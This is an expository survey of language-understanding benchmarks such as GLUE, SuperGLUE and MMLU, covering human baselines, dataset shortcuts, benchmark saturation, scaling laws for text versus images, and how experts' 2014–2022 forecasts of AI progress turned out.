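A network may do well on a single test by using tricks that work only there. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks, including MNLI, RTE and SST-2, and averaged the scores. Some tasks had little training data, a design that favoured pretrained networks because they could carry knowledge from one task to another. GLUE scores some tasks by correlation and others by accuracy, so 100 minus the GLUE score is only a rough measure of how far a network is from a perfect score.

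The gap between the best score on the GLUE benchmark and a perfect 100 shrank from 30 points at the launch in spring 2018 to 19.5 with BERT in October and 11.6 by July 2019. For humans, the gap was 12.9 points. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured it in *Human vs. Muppet* by giving crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task. The workers then labelled up to 500 test items per task, and the majority vote of five people counted as the human answer.

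This baseline favoured the machines in one respect. People had an F1 score of 59.5% and BERT 72.1% at judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT had learned from 364,000 labelled pairs, while Nangia and Bowman could not work out simple instructions that matched the official labels. Much of BERT's lead may come from knowing the labelling conventions, just as ImageNet's human annotators lost points because they did not know all the categories. The human lead over BERT across GLUE grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points on items where all five people agreed. Expertise also mattered, as linguistics students in an earlier study scored 71.3 at judging whether sentences are grammatical and the crowd workers scored 66.4.

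People also learned from much less data. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT's fine-tuning to 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, below the 87.1 that people reached after 20 practice examples.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks. They collected about 30 proposals, tested a BERT-based system and people on the suitable ones, and dropped tasks that were too easy for the system or too hard for untrained people. They kept two tasks from GLUE, RTE and a test of what a pronoun refers to, and expected the remaining gaps between systems and people on both to be difficult to close. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa, another pretrained transformer, scored 90.3 overall, above the human score of 89.8.

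*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human scores came from majority votes, some of them on only 100 test items per task. If people get 90 of 100 items right, chance alone makes that score uncertain by about six points in either direction, so a half-point lead over it means little.

### Exam questions without fine-tuning

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020, tests knowledge more than reading. It has nearly 16,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, such as law, medicine and physics. Systems usually answer after seeing a few sample questions, without fine-tuning for the test.

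When the MMLU exam was introduced in 2020, OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 had an error rate of 56%, compared with 75% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 13.6% in March 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 10.0% that December. The error rate fell by an average of about 41% a year. The comparison with people is looser than for the other tests because no group of experts took the whole exam. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated an expert error rate of 10.2%, based partly on the scores of the top 5% of candidates in real exams. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

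| Test | Released | Human error | Machines reach it | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 8.8% | September 2018 | 27 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 12.9 points | July 2019 | 15 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 10.5% | March 2019 | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 10.2 points | January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 10.2% (estimate) | December 2023 | 39 months |

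In image classification, machines took three years from AlexNet to pass the trained annotator. They took less time on four of these five language tests. The comparison makes progress in language look somewhat faster than it was, because the count for images starts with the first neural network to win the contest, whereas neural networks for language were already improving quickly when GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE appeared.

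### Patterns in the test data

A system can score high without understanding the text if patterns in the test data reveal the answers. In SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. According to The Gradient, Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that the workers often added a negation to write a contradiction, and left out details such as gender or number to write a sentence that followed. A program given only the second sentence got about 67% of the answers right, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing among three options.

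Robin Jia and Percy Liang had found a similar weakness in question answering in 2017. They took paragraphs from SQuAD and added a distracting sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer. The average F1 score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Many systems had apparently learned to pick the phrase that looked most related to the question, which usually worked because every paragraph in the original SQuAD contained an answer.

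Pretraining alone did not stop models from relying on superficial cues. Tom McCoy and colleagues (2019) tested BERT on pairs like "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT did far worse than chance on such pairs, because it treated shared words as a sign that the second sentence followed from the first.

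These results show that a score near the human level does not imply human reading ability, but they are weaker evidence that the gains were not real. A program that uses only the second sentence of each SNLI pair has an error of about 33%, whereas ELMo's was 11%, so ELMo must have used much more than the cues in that sentence. The weaknesses also depended on the training data. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that systems trained on examples like Jia and Liang's were no longer easily fooled by them, and McCoy and colleagues found that BERT did much better after training on pairs like theirs. But a system that has learned to handle one kind of misleading example may still be fooled by another.

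Harder tests built to block the shortcuts are more informative. SQuAD 2.0 penalizes systems that always pick the most related phrase, yet the best score on it rose from 66% in 2018 to 93% in 2020. The pronoun task in GLUE was built from sentences written to contain no statistical cues. As late as May 2019, no system beat the 65% that comes from always giving the more common answer. By July the best score was 90%, compared with about 96% for people, though extra training examples generated by a program helped. On a separate set of sentence pairs that experts wrote for GLUE, however, the systems of 2019 scored only 0.42 on a correlation measure, while people scored 0.80. The systems failed almost completely on some forms of logic, such as "or".

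### Saturation by 2026

Developers stop reporting a test once their models do well on it. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had scored above 80%. Twenty-three of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Tests of reading comprehension and common sense had been the main measures of progress in 2018, but the three companies had adopted no new ones after 2023.

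A fixed threshold such as 80% cannot show whether a test still separates the best models. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues addresses that question directly. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divides the gap by an estimate of random error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the square root of the number of test questions. An index near 1 means that the top models' scores are too close to tell apart, and a test counts as saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the top scores range from 90% to 92%. Then m is 100, the random error is about 4 points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, so the test is saturated.

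Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. These counts depend strongly on using the square root of the number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues chose so that very large tests would not dominate. With the actual number of questions, the random error in the example would be 0.4 points, and the index would be nearly zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that about half are saturated.

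Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. The selection of tests may have weakened the trend, because Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks still in active use, and developers tend to abandon saturated ones. In a model that considered several properties together, age and the number of test questions had the most consistent associations with saturation. The association with test size is partly arithmetic, because a larger test has a smaller estimated random error and so a lower saturation index for the same gap in scores.

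Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Tests written by experts were saturated less often than other tests of similar age.

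## Why the gains in language came later

Neural networks sharply reduced errors in image classification in 2012, in translation in 2015 and 2016, and on most tests of language understanding in 2018. These dates come from a few famous benchmarks, which may not be typical. Records for thousands of other benchmarks show a similar but less clear delay between vision and language.

### The delay across many tasks

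Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in language. They took the data from Papers With Code, a website that gathered benchmark scores from research papers. Because the benchmarks use different scales, they expressed each new record as a share of the whole gain on that benchmark:

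relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

If the successive records on a test are 50%, 60%, 70% and 75%, the three steps count as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The steps on any benchmark add up to 1, so this measure shows when progress came but not how much there was.

Image classification progressed continuously from 2013. In language, Ott and colleagues found only modest steps until 2018, then "a slight clustering" of large ones around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language systems improved a great deal in those years, while test scores still had room to rise. But the cluster may be partly a product of arithmetic, because researchers created many new language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, and a benchmark with only three records has just two steps, which must average half of the benchmark's total gain.

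Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 score curves from 654 benchmarks by shape. In 460 of them the record rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat before a late jump. These counts combine vision and language, so they do not show which field had more late jumps. Some vision tasks also advanced late. Notable advances began in 2016 in 3D vision and in 2017 in image generation, and those in learning from a few examples came in 2018 and 2019. Any explanation based on the difference between pictures and words therefore has to account for these late vision tasks.

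Papers With Code is incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited a random sample of 20 datasets and estimated that the site held about a third of all record results. The estimate is uncertain because only 14 of the papers contained a record that the site had missed, and the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 60%. Missing records make progress look more sudden than it was, because two small improvements appear as one large one when the result between them is absent.

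Once language systems began to improve quickly, they reached human scores sooner than vision systems had. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) observed in *Dynabench* that machines used to take decades to pass the human score on popular benchmarks and now routinely take only a few years. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes an extension of the same platform, puts the time to saturation at several years for ImageNet, Switchboard and MNIST (handwritten digits), and at about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The one-year figure is rough, since machines took 27 months to reach the human score on SQuAD.

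Some of this speed came from easy tests. Kiela and colleagues describe a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. In 2021, systems that scored over 90% on the older tests SNLI and MNLI could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of this set, where guessing among three answers would give about 33%.

### Power laws in four fields

Manning suggested that dramatic gains might be possible only in signal processing. If he was right, networks should learn faster from pictures and sound than from words. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured how fast networks learn in four fields. They trained networks on a small part of a dataset, then repeatedly increased the data to roughly twice as much, and looked for the best network size at each step. The experiments took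 about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

In every field the results followed a power law:

error = a × (amount of training data)^(−b)

The number a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how quickly it falls. Researchers call such a fitted formula a scaling law. Halving the error requires 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is about 10 times as much for an exponent of 0.3 and about 20,000 times as much for an exponent of 0.07.

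| Task | Measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times as much |
| Image classification | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

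Tokens are the units a model predicts, here words or pieces of words. The largest figures in the last column are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since rounding 0.0656 to 0.07 reduces 39,000 to 20,000.

These results support Manning's suggestion less strongly than they seem to, because the bottom two rows measure loss, which can behave quite differently from error. Suppose a network gives the right next word a probability of 2%, a loss of about 4. After more training it gives that word 14%, a loss of about 2, but it still gives a wrong word 20%. The loss has halved, yet the network's best guess is still wrong. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found the opposite pattern when they trained transformers to generate images and then fine-tuned them to classify ImageNet pictures. Larger networks kept getting better at classification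 even when their loss at generating images had almost stopped falling.

Translation is a fairer comparison because its performance is measured as an error rate, but its exponent is still less than half that of speech.

### How a floor changes the exponent

The power law of Hestness and colleagues has no floor, which means that enough data would eventually bring the error to zero. This can't be right for text. A sentence that begins "The food was" may continue with "delicious" or "cold", and no amount of training will reveal which word a particular writer chose. Translation has the same problem, since a good translation may differ from the one in the answer key. Hestness and colleagues expected such a limit in most real applications but had not reached it in their experiments. A more realistic formula adds it:

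loss = floor + a × (amount of training data)^(−b)

Fitting a power law without a floor can make learning look much slower than it is. Suppose a language model has a loss of 5, of which 3 is the floor, and the remaining 2 falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.3. With 100 times as much data, the removable part falls to 0.5 and the total to 3.5. A researcher who fits a power law without a floor to these two results will get an exponent of about 0.08 and conclude that halving the loss takes about 8,000 times as much data. In fact, the total can't be halved, because 2.5 is below the floor, while the removable part halves with only 10 times as much data.

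In the translation results, the exponent depends heavily on the choice of formula. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size of the network fixed and included a floor in the formula, the exponents were 0.30 and 0.36, about the same as for images and speech. When they used the best network size for each amount of data and left out the floor, the exponent was 0.128. The larger exponents may not be the true ones, because a network of fixed size also stops improving when it runs out of capacity. But because the exponent can nearly triple with the choice of formula, it is weak evidence about the nature of language.

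Estimating the floor for text is difficult. Henighan and colleagues trained similar transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematical problems, and estimated a floor for the images, the video and the mathematics. For ordinary language, even the largest models of the time gave no meaningful estimate. Their exponents for the fall in loss as computing power grows therefore account for a floor in images (0.10 to 0.19) but not in language (0.048), which makes language look worse.

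The image exponents also depended on image resolution. The exponent was 0.19 for photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and 0.10 for the same collection at 32 by 32. Since the exponent can nearly double within one modality, a difference between text and images need not come from the modality.

### Text and images under one formula

Several groups have since used formulas with a floor for both text and images. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, studied six image datasets and three text datasets. At the core of their formula are separate terms for the amount of data, n, and the number of weights in the network, m:

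error = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

The floor is c. With a further adjustment, the error levels off at the rate expected from guessing when the network or dataset is tiny. The data exponent α was 0.75 for ImageNet and 0.74 for the largest text dataset, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Across all the datasets, it ranged from 0.40 to 1.10 for images and from 0.74 to 1.01 for text. These exponents are much higher than those of Hestness and colleagues because the formulas differ, so they can be compared only with one another. Within the study, networks did not learn more slowly from text than from images.

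Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested whether their formula could predict results it had not been fitted to. They fitted it only to results from networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of weights, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and predicted the results of all larger combinations. The average deviation was 4.5% for ImageNet and 0.5% for the Wikipedia text.

The fitted floors are less reliable. The values for ImageNet imply that top-1 error could never fall below about 20%, but the record is now about 9%. The record systems used different designs and often extra training data, so a fitted floor applies only to one family of networks trained in one way.

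More recent studies train transformers to predict the next token in several kinds of data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) first used a separate network to turn each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list of 8,192, much as a text is a sequence of words from a dictionary. They found a higher exponent for text than for images, the reverse of what Hestness and colleagues found. Halving the removable loss would take about 23 times as much text but about 200 times as much image data.

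Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* and found almost identical scaling exponents for plain text and captioned pictures. But their models take in pictures and produce only text, so the exponent for captioned pictures partly reflects how well the models predict the words of a caption.

In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (October 2026), Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues report higher exponents for images and speech than for text. Halving the removable loss takes about 8 times as much text and about 4 times as much image or speech data, a far smaller gap than the one from 2017. They warn that the exponents probably depend on how the data is divided into tokens and on the choice of loss.

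| Study | Text | Images | Speech or other audio | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.30 | No |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 0.74 to 1.01 | 0.40 to 1.10 | – | Yes |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.34 (with captions) | – | Yes |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.52 | Yes |

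These studies disagree on whether networks learn faster from images or from text. They would agree if networks generally learned faster from signals than from symbols. Of the four that include a floor, one has images ahead, one has text ahead, and two show no clear difference. None of the four shows a gap close to the one between 9 times and 39,000 times as much data.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) examines how to divide a growing computing budget between a larger network and more data. In its standard networks, 100 times as much computing power called for about 18 times as much image data but only 11 times as much text. The need for data therefore grew faster for vision than for language, although this does not show how fast errors fall. Khandelwal and colleagues, who used a different design, found that computing power should be divided evenly between network size and data for both images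 and text.

A weaker version of Manning's suggestion fits the evidence better. Words already carry much of the information that a language system needs, so engineers could build good systems without neural networks. Vision systems had to start from pixel values, which individually carry almost none of the information they need, and the hand-designed features of 2011 lost many details of a picture. Neural networks therefore had more room to improve on existing methods in vision than in language. This could explain why their first gains in language were small, but it gives no reason to expect language to stay behind.

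### Labelled examples

Most language tasks had far fewer labelled examples than image classification. When Hestness and colleagues trained image classifiers on small parts of ImageNet, the networks did little better than guessing with fewer than about 25 pictures per category. Their error began to follow a power law only above that number. AlexNet was trained on about 1,200 pictures per category, whereas the sentence-pair test RTE has about 2,500 training examples in total. The threshold of 25 applies only to these image networks, but other tasks probably have a similar one.

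Results from pretraining also suggest that a shortage of labels held language tasks back, since pretraining helped ULMFiT most where labels were scarce. BERT's results fit this explanation less well. BERT reduced the error slightly less on RTE than on MNLI, a similar test with far more training examples. If a lack of labels had been the only obstacle, pretraining should have helped more on RTE. Perhaps RTE has too few examples for even a pretrained network to learn the task well. But the large gain on MNLI suggests that pretraining also taught BERT things about language that the labelled sentence pairs did not.

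### Network designs and computing power

The gains in language may also have come later because suitable networks did not yet exist. Convolutional networks, the design behind AlexNet, were already old in 2012 and ran well on graphics processors. Recurrent networks, the usual choice for text, use these processors inefficiently because they process words one at a time. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 and the transformer in 2017.

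Hestness and colleagues' results seem to count against this explanation, though they may not extend to transformers, which the team did not test. Different model designs changed the height of the curve but not its exponent. Two kinds of recurrent network had exponents within about 1% of each other when predicting words, and two quite different speech recognisers also had matching exponents.

A better design can matter a great deal even if it changes only the height of the curve. If a new design lowers the loss by a quarter, the exponent for the loss in image classification, 0.35, implies that the old design would need 2.3 times as much data to catch up. The exponent for predicting words implies about 80 times as much. The second figure is probably too high, because that exponent comes from a formula that sets no floor on the loss, but a better design is still worth a lot of data when more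 data helps only slowly.

Some gains came from recurrent networks, which were used in the neural translation systems of 2015 and 2016 and in the pretrained networks ULMFiT and ELMo. The larger reductions in error came with pretrained transformers, which learned from much more text. BERT's training text contained 3.3 billion words, about 32 times as many as the Wikipedia text used for ULMFiT. If Hestness and colleagues' curve for predicting words extends that far, this increase alone would lower the loss by about 20%.

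The effects of design and computing power are hard to separate, because one of the transformer's main advantages was processing more text on the same chips. Training the larger BERT model took 256 chip-days, compared with 10 to 12 for AlexNet. In 2012 few language researchers could have trained a network like BERT even if they had known the design.

The new designs also worked outside language. Ott and colleagues point out that language researchers borrowed convolutional networks from vision when that field was advancing quickly, and that vision researchers later borrowed transformers from language. Henighan and colleagues needed only minor changes to use transformers on images, video and mathematics. The gains in language seem to have come later because they depended on a general-purpose design, while vision already had a good specialized one.

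### Limits of the answer keys

A record may stop improving because it has reached the limit of its answer key, but Ott and colleagues also mention a lack of technical progress and a loss of interest among researchers. The shape of the curve alone does not show which reason applies. For example, the best models' scores on the LiveBench test are now too close to tell apart. The scores are only about 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues suspect that the models have stalled rather than completed the task.

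Later results show that the earlier systems had not reached the limit on most of the early language tests. Pretrained networks sharply cut the errors in parsing and name recognition, measured against the same answer keys. Part-of-speech tagging is the main exception.

The labels for language tasks weren't especially bad either. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the film reviews had half ImageNet's rate of wrong labels. Image classification had more room to improve in 2012 because its error rate was much higher, not because its labels were cleaner.

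### Which explanations survive

If labelled data and suitable networks together determined the timing, tasks with many labelled examples should have improved as soon as a suitable network was available, and tasks with few should have improved only after pretraining was introduced. The cases in the previous sections mostly follow this pattern.

| Task | Labelled training data | First large fall in error | Main change |
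|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1.2 million pictures | 2012 | Convolutional network on graphics processors |
| Translation | Up to tens of millions of sentence pairs | 2015–2016 | Recurrent networks with attention |
| Questions about a passage | About 100,000 questions | 2016 | New dataset, followed by recurrent networks |
| Parsing | About a million words | After 2016 | Pretraining |
| Judging whether a sentence follows (RTE) | About 2,500 examples | 2018 | Pretraining |

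Translation is the most informative case because it separates the two causes. Errors fell soon after recurrent networks with attention arrived, without any pretraining. The input and output are both words, so the type of data did not prevent a large gain. Human translations were plentiful long before 2014, and phrase-based systems had learned from them for years, so data alone was not enough to produce that gain.

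Question answering had the opposite problem, because recurrent networks already existed but a large set of questions did not. SQuAD supplied one, and errors fell sharply within months of its release, although that drop is measured from a first attempt at the task.

Most of the delay therefore came from a lack of sufficient labelled data, suitable networks and the computing power to train them. Faults in the answer keys explain the slow progress in tagging but little else. The idea that symbols are inherently harder to learn from than signals has the least support. The older language systems were already strong, which probably made the first gains smaller.

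The evidence is too limited to show more precisely how much each change contributed. The transformer, larger training texts and more computing power all arrived within about two years, and pretraining used all three. The table also covers only five tasks, and many researchers moved into neural language processing over the same period, which could have sped up progress on all five.

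## Expert predictions about vision and language, and how they turned out

In 2014 and 2015, researchers could not yet know that language tasks were held back mainly by a lack of labelled data and suitable networks. They had to guess whether progress in language would follow the same course as in vision. Several made public predictions, some with dates. In later surveys and contests, participants were asked directly for dates or test scores, which made their forecasts easier to check.

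### The predictions of 2014 and 2015

According to Manning, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research laboratory, said in June 2015 that language understanding was the next big step for deep learning and that machines would come to understand "entire sentences and paragraphs". He gave no date then, but two months later, in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), he guessed that virtual helpers with an unprecedented mastery of language would arrive in two to five years. He expected doubts about deep learning for language to end sooner, "within a year or two". He compared the situation to computer vision just before 2012, when neural networks were starting to work but users of older methods were not yet convinced.

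In November 2014, Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said he expected the most exciting progress over the next five years to be in understanding text and videos. He said he would be disappointed if no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what had happened by the end of that period. He also expected a chip in the ear to work like the Babel fish, the translating fish in Douglas Adams's novels, "in a few years time".

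| Forecast | Deadline | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: the doubts about language will end | August 2017 | Neural networks had overtaken phrase-based translation but had barely improved name recognition |
| LeCun: virtual helpers with a mastery of language | August 2020 | GPT-3 wrote fluent text, but ChatGPT was still two years away |
| Hinton: a system that retells a YouTube video | November 2019 | Research systems wrote short captions for short clips |
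| Hinton: a translator in the ear | "A few years" | Earbuds offered translation with the help of a phone |

LeCun was right to expect errors on language tasks to fall as they had in vision after 2012. His timing was also right for translation, but the large falls in error on most tests of language understanding came in 2018, about a year after his deadline. His forecast about helpers is harder to score because he did not specify what level of language mastery would count as "unprecedented". GPT-3 arguably reached such a level in 2020, although it was not yet a practical assistant.

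LeCun seemed to have lost interest in language by 2018, the year that pretrained networks transformed the field. The blog post *Language is the next frontier* quotes him ranking it "number 300 in the list of 500 problems" in a debate with Manning. He may have changed his mind less than the post suggests, because he had already told MIT Technology Review in 2015 that language itself was "not that complicated" and that the hard part was common sense, such as knowing that a bottle leaves the room with the person who carries it.

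Hinton's forecast covered both fields and was more accurate about language. By July 2019, machines had passed the human scores on SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE. This was a large advance within his five years, though still short of "really understanding text". Machines still could not retell what happened in an ordinary video. Vision's lead since 2012 was in naming objects in single photographs and did not extend to following events in a film.

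### The doubters and the undated remarks

Michael Jordan gave no date for his doubts to be tested, but he did give an example that anyone could check. Gomes (2014) asked him in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* what he would work on if he had a billion dollars for language research. Jordan suggested questions like "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" Google was unlikely to give a useful answer at the time, partly because it handled the word "not" badly. He expected progress to start in narrow domains and widen, as it had in vision, where face recognition came first, and in speech, where single words came before sentences. How far it went would depend on the available data and labels.

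Jordan also observed, in remarks collected in FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*, that most successes of deep learning relied on labelled examples and huge amounts of data. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told MIT Technology Review that people might never have enough data for language. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a view closer to Manning's suggestion about signal processing. He argued that neural networks were good at turning pixels or sound waves into categories, but that understanding language could not be reduced to that kind of problem.

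Jordan and Marcus were right that labels were scarce, but pretraining soon reduced the need for them. Jordan had also expected narrow tasks to come before general training, and pretraining reversed that order. His only forecast with a timeframe was about data analysis as a whole. He predicted that too many broken promises would lead to a backlash, a "big-data winter", within two to five years, but this did not happen.

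Jordan was more accurate about vision. In 2014 he warned that naming one object in a picture was a small part of the problem, and that relating many objects in a scene to one another was far from solved. The slower progress in object detection and localisation supports his view.

Neil Lawrence compared language research to a rabbit in the headlights, "waiting to be flattened". This is the best-known prediction of the period, but the weakest as a forecast, because he gave no date and did not say what being flattened would mean. In *'NLP is a Rabbit in the Headlights' quote* (2016) he called the remark "slightly glib" and said it had followed one by Yoshua Bengio. In *Digested Thoughts on the Panel on Future of Deep Learning* (2015) he described himself as a "critical friend" of deep learning, so he was not speaking as its representative. Neural networks did replace most of the older methods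 within a few years, but largely because language researchers adopted them.

Bengio's advice at the same panel held up better. Cho (2015) reports in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* that Bengio said deep learning had not yet revolutionised language, though progress over the previous year had been huge. He wanted more work on learning without labels, and three other panellists agreed. Cho wrote from rough notes and paraphrased the speakers, so the wording is uncertain. Learning from unlabelled text produced the gains of 2018, though Bengio had not predicted a date.

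### The survey of 2016

Statements by a few famous researchers may not represent the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a broader survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, conducted in May and June 2016. Of the people contacted, 21% (352) responded. The survey listed 32 milestones, each considered by a random group of at least 24 respondents. Some respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible after a fixed number of years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

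In 2023, Levermore judged whether laboratories had publicly met each milestone, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, and the essayist Scott Alexander estimated the year in which AI had first met it, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows ten of the milestones in vision, speech and language. The forecast dates are medians, so half the respondents gave at least an even chance that the milestone would be met by that date. The last column comes from a 2022 repeat of the survey.

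| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Levermore, early 2023 | Year met, according to Alexander | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision: group unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | Met | 2021 | 2025 |
| Vision: recognise an object after one labelled picture | 2024 | Not met | Not yet | 2027 |
| Vision: show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | Met | 2021 | 2027 |
| Speech: transcribe varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | Met | 2022 | 2027 |
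| Speech: read aloud indistinguishably from a person | 2026 | Not met | Not yet | 2027 |
| Language: translate like a fluent amateur | 2023 | Not met | Not yet | 2027 |
| Language: answer simple factual questions | 2021 | Met | 2022 | 2026–2027 |
| Language: answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Met | 2022 | 2027 |
| Language: answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | Met | 2022 | 2032 |
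| Language: write a school history essay | 2023 | Not met | 2023 | 2025 |

The 2016 forecasts were not clearly worse for either field. In vision, one milestone arrived half a year later than forecast and another arrived five years earlier. In language, the milestones that Alexander counted as met ranged from a year late to four years early. Early arrivals look more common than they were, because in a review written in 2023, a milestone expected in 2026 could only count as early or undecided.

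### How good the 2016 forecasts were

Levermore counted 10 of all 32 milestones as met, against about 9 that the experts had expected by then. He measured their accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, so their overall sense of pace was good.

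There is less evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave all 32 milestones a 31% chance, the share Levermore judged met, would also have scored about 0.21. No one knew that share in 2016, though, and the scoring method penalised the experts by counting a forecast of 10% within three years and 50% within ten as only 10% after five and a half. When Levermore shuffled the experts' dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so their ranking of the tasks probably contained some information. He thought AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

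Several verdicts were open to argument:

- The transcription milestone asks for a variety of accents, in a noisy environment, at the level of a typical person. OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers in some tests, which favoured counting it as met, but an informal trial on a noisy recording suggested that a typical person would do better. Alexander's own tables disagree: one dates the milestone to 2022, and another lists it as unmet.
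- The verdict that machines could not translate like a fluent amateur rested on weak evidence, including the opinions of three bilingual acquaintances. Others tried ChatGPT and reached the opposite conclusion. The later WMT contests favour the machines in many languages.
- The essay milestone was unmet in February 2023, when the available examples had received poor or middling marks, and apparently met weeks later, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot wrote better ones. Counting it would have raised the experts' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

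That last change is as large as some of the differences between the experts and the simulated alternatives. Changing two other verdicts had already moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The overall result is good evidence that the experts were not wildly wrong, but 32 milestones are too few for a reliable finer comparison.

The form of the survey's questions also affected the answers. In one question about image classification, researchers asked for the year with an even chance of success chose 2020, but those asked for the probability of success by 2026 also said 50%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer, along with the individual forecast curves, so their headline dates of 2024 for translation and 2026 for essays are later than the medians in the table.

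### The repeat of 2022

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey that suggested growing optimism, as the predicted dates for several near-term milestones had moved earlier since 2016. The pattern reversed in summer 2022, when Grace repeated her survey with the same wording. AI had met nine of the milestones by the time of Alexander's review, all earlier than the new respondents expected. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being met so early.

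Some of these milestones had already been met when the survey was taken. The respondents expected machines to group unfamiliar objects in 2025, although Alexander dates this to 2021. They were equally wrong about milestones that had not yet been met, which suggests that the errors did not come from misreading questions about past achievements. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the respondents had placed four to ten years away. The order in which they expected machines to achieve the tasks barely correlated with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

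Alexander suspects that respondents partly report a conventional distance from the present, placing any task that sounds moderately hard five to ten years away, whatever the year. Between the surveys, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years if this habit were the whole explanation, and not at all if respondents had fixed dates in mind and had learned nothing new. By this account, the 2016 panel did well partly because the usual answer happened to fit the next six years, and the 2022 panel gave much the same answer just before a burst of progress in language. The 2022 errors therefore do not show that language is harder to forecast than vision, since the respondents also predicted a future date for a vision task that machines could already do.

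### Steinhardt's tournament

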